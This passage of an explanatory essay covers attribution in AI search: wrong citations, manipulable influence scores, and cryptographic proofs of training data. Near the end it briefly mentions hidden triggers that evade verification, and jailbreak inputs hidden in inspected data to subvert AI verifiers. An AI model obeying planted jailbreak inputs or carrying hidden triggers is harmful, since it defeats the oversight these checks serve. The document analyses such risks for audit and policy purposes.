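Publishers can also withhold their content from training and from *grounding*, the use of fetched pages to write or check an answer. But Google doesn't have to remove content its search models have already learned from. If the financial journalist opts out now, her columns should disappear from the citations, while the model keeps what it learned from them. An answer might then depend more on her work than on any page it cites, and the CMA's rule wouldn't require Google to name her.

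### Missing and wrong citations

Chatbots have done poorly in tests of their citations, although most of these tests are from 2025 and the systems have changed since. Kochetkov cites a 2026 finding by Hardinges and Bejan that leading search-connected models gave no attribution in more than 30% of responses.

AI search systems read more pages than they cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, examined about 14,000 conversations. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question but cited only three or four. Google's Gemini answered 34% of questions without explicitly fetching any page.

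Wrong citations are common too. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Of 200 citations from Grok 3, 154 led to error pages. The test was hard, and few people use a chatbot to identify a quotation. In a more ordinary test that year, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

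A working link to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it is more likely to mislead than a broken link. Anyone who clicks on a broken link can see that it's broken, but most readers won't check whether a working link supports the sentence.

### One paragraph with all three

The chatbot's advice to buy an index fund could have a watermark and cite two pages, and the company could also display a list of similar training text.

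| What comes with the advice | What the man can learn | What he still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | This company's AI probably wrote the paragraph | Whether the advice is good, or what it is based on |
| Link to a regulator's guide to fund fees | The chatbot fetched the guide, and he can check the fees there | Whether the model would have written the same thing without it |
| Link to a fund company's sales page | The chatbot also fetched a page from a company with something to sell | Whether that page affected the recommendation |
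| List of similar training text | Other writers have made the same points | Whether any of those texts influenced the answer |

The two links help him most, because he can compare the advice with the regulator's guide and see that the other page is an advertisement. The training list might contain better articles than either, but he would have to judge each one himself.

If a user copies only the words of a chatbot's answer into an email to his sister, the links to its sources are lost. Nobody can recover them from the text, because they depended on what the chatbot fetched that day. The watermark survives unless he rewrites most of the paragraph. His sister could get the list of similar training text again by pasting the paragraph into the company's search tool.

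## Checking that a trace is true

When the man's sister pastes the paragraph into the company's tool, she can read the documents it returns, but she can't tell whether they were in the training data or whether the company left others out. The company can tell, but it may have reasons to prefer showing some documents over others. For example, it would probably rather show her a licensed newspaper article than a pirated book.

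### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, distinguishes two situations in which people ask for explanations. When engineers debug their own model, they all want an accurate explanation. But when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to contest it, the bank benefits from an explanation that is hard to challenge.

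The bank can find a convenient explanation without lying. A complicated model generally has no single correct account of how much each input contributed to a decision, so every method relies on assumptions. Bordt and colleagues applied four common methods to the same prediction about the same person. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of the 12 inputs, while DiCE gave the most to the ninth. The bank can choose the method, its settings, and the group of people it compares the applicant with. It can also choose the model itself, since equally accurate models can treat borderline cases differently.

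An outside examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, but one who can query the model freely would learn more by testing its decisions directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give companies discretion over how they explain decisions would have to forbid opaque models and favour interpretable ones.

Their argument concerns explanations based on a person's own data, and only part of it applies to training-data attribution. Influence means the effect of retraining without an example, whichever method estimates it, so a dispute about influence has a correct answer once the parties agree on what to remove and how to retrain. But nobody will retrain a large language model to settle a dispute, so in practice the company chooses among estimates.

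Those estimates often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. One test measured how often a method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same family, such as two that use gradients. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for keyword methods paired with text-embedding models. A regulator or a contract could name a method in advance to stop a company from picking the most convenient one, but the company would still control the model.

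### Raising a score without harming the model

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a company that pays data vendors according to influence scores and secretly favours one of them. The company does not alter the data and calculates the scores honestly, but it searches for slightly different model parameters that give the favoured vendor's item a higher score than any other.

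They tested this on logistic regression models that classify images, using 50 randomly chosen training images from each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the honest model | Images moved to first place with accuracy within 3 points | Images moved to first place at any accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% |

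Even without a limit on accuracy, the models' accuracy fell by less than 6 percentage points. A cruder attack, which gave the chosen image extra weight in training, never moved that image to first place.

Yadav and colleagues also changed influence scores by multiplying all of a model's parameters by the same number. Suppose a scorecard gives a borrower log-odds of −1.4, or about a 20% chance of default. Doubling the parameters makes the log-odds −2.8, or about 6%. If the bank doubles its cut-off too, every applicant gets the same decision as before. But the influence scores change, because they depend on the size of the model's errors, which has changed.

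An inspector with the parameters and the training data could detect that the parameters had been doubled, because honest training of a logistic regression ends where the average gradient is zero, and it isn't zero at the doubled parameters. This check would work much less well for a neural network, whose training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Yadav and colleagues tested only simple models, and they proved that some training items can't reach the top of the ranking no matter what the parameters are.

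Data vendors can cheat without the company's help. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), Wang, Deng and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its model periodically and pays for the most influential items. A dishonest vendor queries the current model, makes small changes to its own data that increase the model's errors, and submits the altered data for the next round. Because unusual items tend to be influential, this raised the vendor's share of the payments to between 1.85 and 6.43 times its honest level. A second attack, which required knowledge of the developer's data and training method, raised the share to between 2 and 4.56 times that level.

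Similar attacks work in other settings. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations, such as hospitals, that train a shared model without pooling their records. When one participant added a few artificial examples of categories missing from its own data, its measured contribution rose and most of the others' fell, while the model stayed about as accurate. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that an attacker can manipulate another type of influence score with access only to a model's outputs.

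One defence is to give each score a guaranteed range instead of a single value. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the obvious way of calculating such ranges couldn't certify the order of any two training examples, and proposes a better one. The ranges account only for limited changes in the data, so they wouldn't show whether a company had chosen its parameters dishonestly.

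### What a checker needs

Calculating influence normally requires the model's design, its trained parameters, the complete training data and a lot of computing power. MAGIC also requires the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. For a commercial chatbot, only the developer has all of this.

Zhang and colleagues tested what an outsider can do without the model's parameters. They trained a substitute model on the same data, calculated TRAK estimates with it, and used the linear datamodeling score to test these estimates against the original design.

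| Original design | Substitute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier | Same design | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 image classifier | Similar design, a quarter of the size | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 image classifier | ResNet-18, more than twice the size | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 language model | Same design | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 language model | DistilGPT2, two-thirds of the size | 0.16 |

A similar design mattered more than a similar size. Training the substitute to imitate the original model's outputs made little difference. An authority that had the data but not the parameters could therefore roughly check a company's ranking. But a mismatch wouldn't prove that the company had cheated, because scores computed honestly can be this inaccurate too.

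All these experiments assume that the outsider has the complete training data. The financial journalist has none of it, so she can't estimate influence. Shen and colleagues distinguish checking that a developer used the data it disclosed from checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is much harder because the checker doesn't know what to look for. Similarly, even if the journalist could confirm that every document in a trace was in the training data, she wouldn't know whether a more influential one was missing from the trace.

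### Proving what a model was trained on

A regulator could repeat the whole training run, but to do this for every model it would need as much computing power as all the developers together. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud develop a cheaper approach, which builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every training item and combines the hashes into one number. This number determines the starting parameters and the order of the data.
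2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier tests the checkpoints on a sample of the data. A model temporarily remembers what it has just seen, so each checkpoint should have an unusually low loss on the data used just before it.
5. The verifier repeats selected parts of the training, starting from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next.

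The first step is meant to stop a dishonest developer from working backwards from the finished model and inventing data, or an order of examples, that would seem to lead to it. Changing even one item changes the starting parameters and the order of all the other items.

Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The new tests used 1% of the data and about 1.3% as much computation as the training, not counting any repeated training. They detected when a developer had joined two training runs or invented checkpoints between them. The memory test missed hidden extra data because the verifier had only the declared data to test. Repeating part of the training revealed the hidden data, even when it made up only 5% of one segment.

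The protocol can miss a modest amount of data added in a few places. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet detect copyright violations, or small changes that give a model a hidden trigger. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data as it goes. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's secrets.

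Later work makes the checks more frequent. *PoTS* (2025) proposes that an auditor check individual updates for hidden triggers. Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes software that records every update by saving a compact fingerprint of the parameters and a hash of the data. A verifier can then check whether a particular text is in the record. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates during training. For a model with 2 billion parameters, recording and repeating updates increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

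If a developer hides data in 500 updates, repeating a random 1% of all updates has an over 99% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to about 40% for 50 updates and 1% for a single update. The method would therefore probably reveal a secret archive of books, but a developer could easily hide one drawing.

The practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter this program, which is a strong assumption because the developer controls the computers and might face a billion-dollar lawsuit.

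A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this problem. It is a piece of data showing that someone carried out a specified calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. Anyone can check it quickly, but producing it takes a long time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proofs for 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one processor. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proofs hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often also a trade secret.

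All these methods establish which data a developer used, but not where it came from, so a developer could still describe a pirated book as licensed. They also don't show what influenced an answer, though they would give an inspector genuine data and checkpoints from which to recalculate a trace. That would stop the company that chooses its parameters dishonestly, which is why Yadav and colleagues recommend such proofs. It wouldn't stop the dishonest vendor, because in that case the developer trains honestly on the data it declares.

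### Where the chain breaks

A correct trace may not reach the original source. Ai2 trains some of its OLMo models to follow instructions with data from Tülu 3, a public collection that includes mathematics problems and solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Suppose the man asks an OLMo chatbot how much €10,000 would grow in ten years at 5% interest, and OLMoTrace matches part of the answer to one of these solutions.

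The document is in OLMo's training data, and anyone can look it up. But GPT-4o may have learned to set out such calculations from a finance textbook. To find out, someone would have to trace GPT-4o's solution to GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. The trace of OLMo's answer would not include the textbook's author, even if the answer followed her method closely.

Identifying the model that generated the synthetic data may be easier. For image generators, *Training Data Attribution* (2024) describes a statistical method that identified the source model with more than 85% accuracy. But extracting training images from a model trained on the synthetic images would recover only the source model's pictures, not the photographs or drawings used to train the source model.

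Models can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these lists, and the copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. Neither text matching nor similarity search would connect an answer about owls to a list of numbers.

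A developer could even deliberately hide its use of a text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on altered versions of a text can make a model reproduce the original word for word, although the training data contain none of the word sequences that the matching test looks for. A search for those sequences would wrongly suggest that the developer hadn't used the text.

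A more ordinary problem is that a company may fine-tune a model without having the data from earlier rounds of training. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes another company's model and sells it to a bank, which fine-tunes it again on its own letters. The bank can calculate influence only for those letters. Its software will list the ten most influential letters even if the answer depends almost entirely on the original model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that connects one round of fine-tuning to a declared dataset. The proof starts from a fingerprint of the model as it was before that round, so each earlier round would need its own proof.

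Some training data may have been deleted, because a licence required the developer to delete an archive when the licence expired or because a customer had her records erased. If the developer kept hashes, it could confirm that a copy from someone else matches a deleted document, but it couldn't calculate influence from them. It could still estimate influence from compressed gradients saved during training, as in Nautival's tool. But the score would be for a document nobody can read, and the developer would have to ensure that the gradients didn't reveal the deleted information.

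### Who could inspect the records

| Remedy | Who can use it | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection | A public authority | Whether the developer's records are accurate | Limited staff and expertise |
| Independent audit | Anyone whom the developer or a law allows to commission one | The same, if the auditor gets full access | The auditor may depend on the developer for work |
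| Court-ordered disclosure | A party to a lawsuit | Whether the data include particular works | Cost, and the need to sue first |
| Open data | Anyone | Membership, and approximate influence | Unsuitable for most licensed or private data |

For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives national authorities full access to the training data where they need it, so an inspector checking the bank's scorecard could recalculate a list of influential borrowers in an afternoon. For general-purpose models, Article 92 lets the AI Office request access to the model, including its source code. Doing the same check on a large chatbot would require computing power and specialists that few authorities have.

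*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI systems could examine confidential material and report only a harmless result, such as whether a developer followed a rule. These systems would have to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions. A dishonest developer could hide such inputs in the data being inspected.

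Private auditors could do some of the checking. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a trust that would license data to developers and verify that they trained on nothing else, using its own staff or outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy. A trust that represents the people who supplied the data would have more reason to check thoroughly than an auditor the developer chooses and pays.

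Courts can already force a developer to open its files, but searching them is slow. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News told a New York court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers the company provided. They said OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of their results. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not its file names and folders, and blamed the loss on a settings change the publishers had requested.

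Open data avoids most of these difficulties. Ai2 publishes OLMo's data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so a sceptic can repeat a search or, with enough hardware, part of the training. But many developers can't publish their data, because they don't own it or because it contains private conversations.

A regulator could at least require those developers to declare the combined hash of their training data before training begins. An inspector, auditor or court could then check whether the dataset a developer hands over years later matches that hash, and could repeat parts of the training to check that the developer used that dataset.
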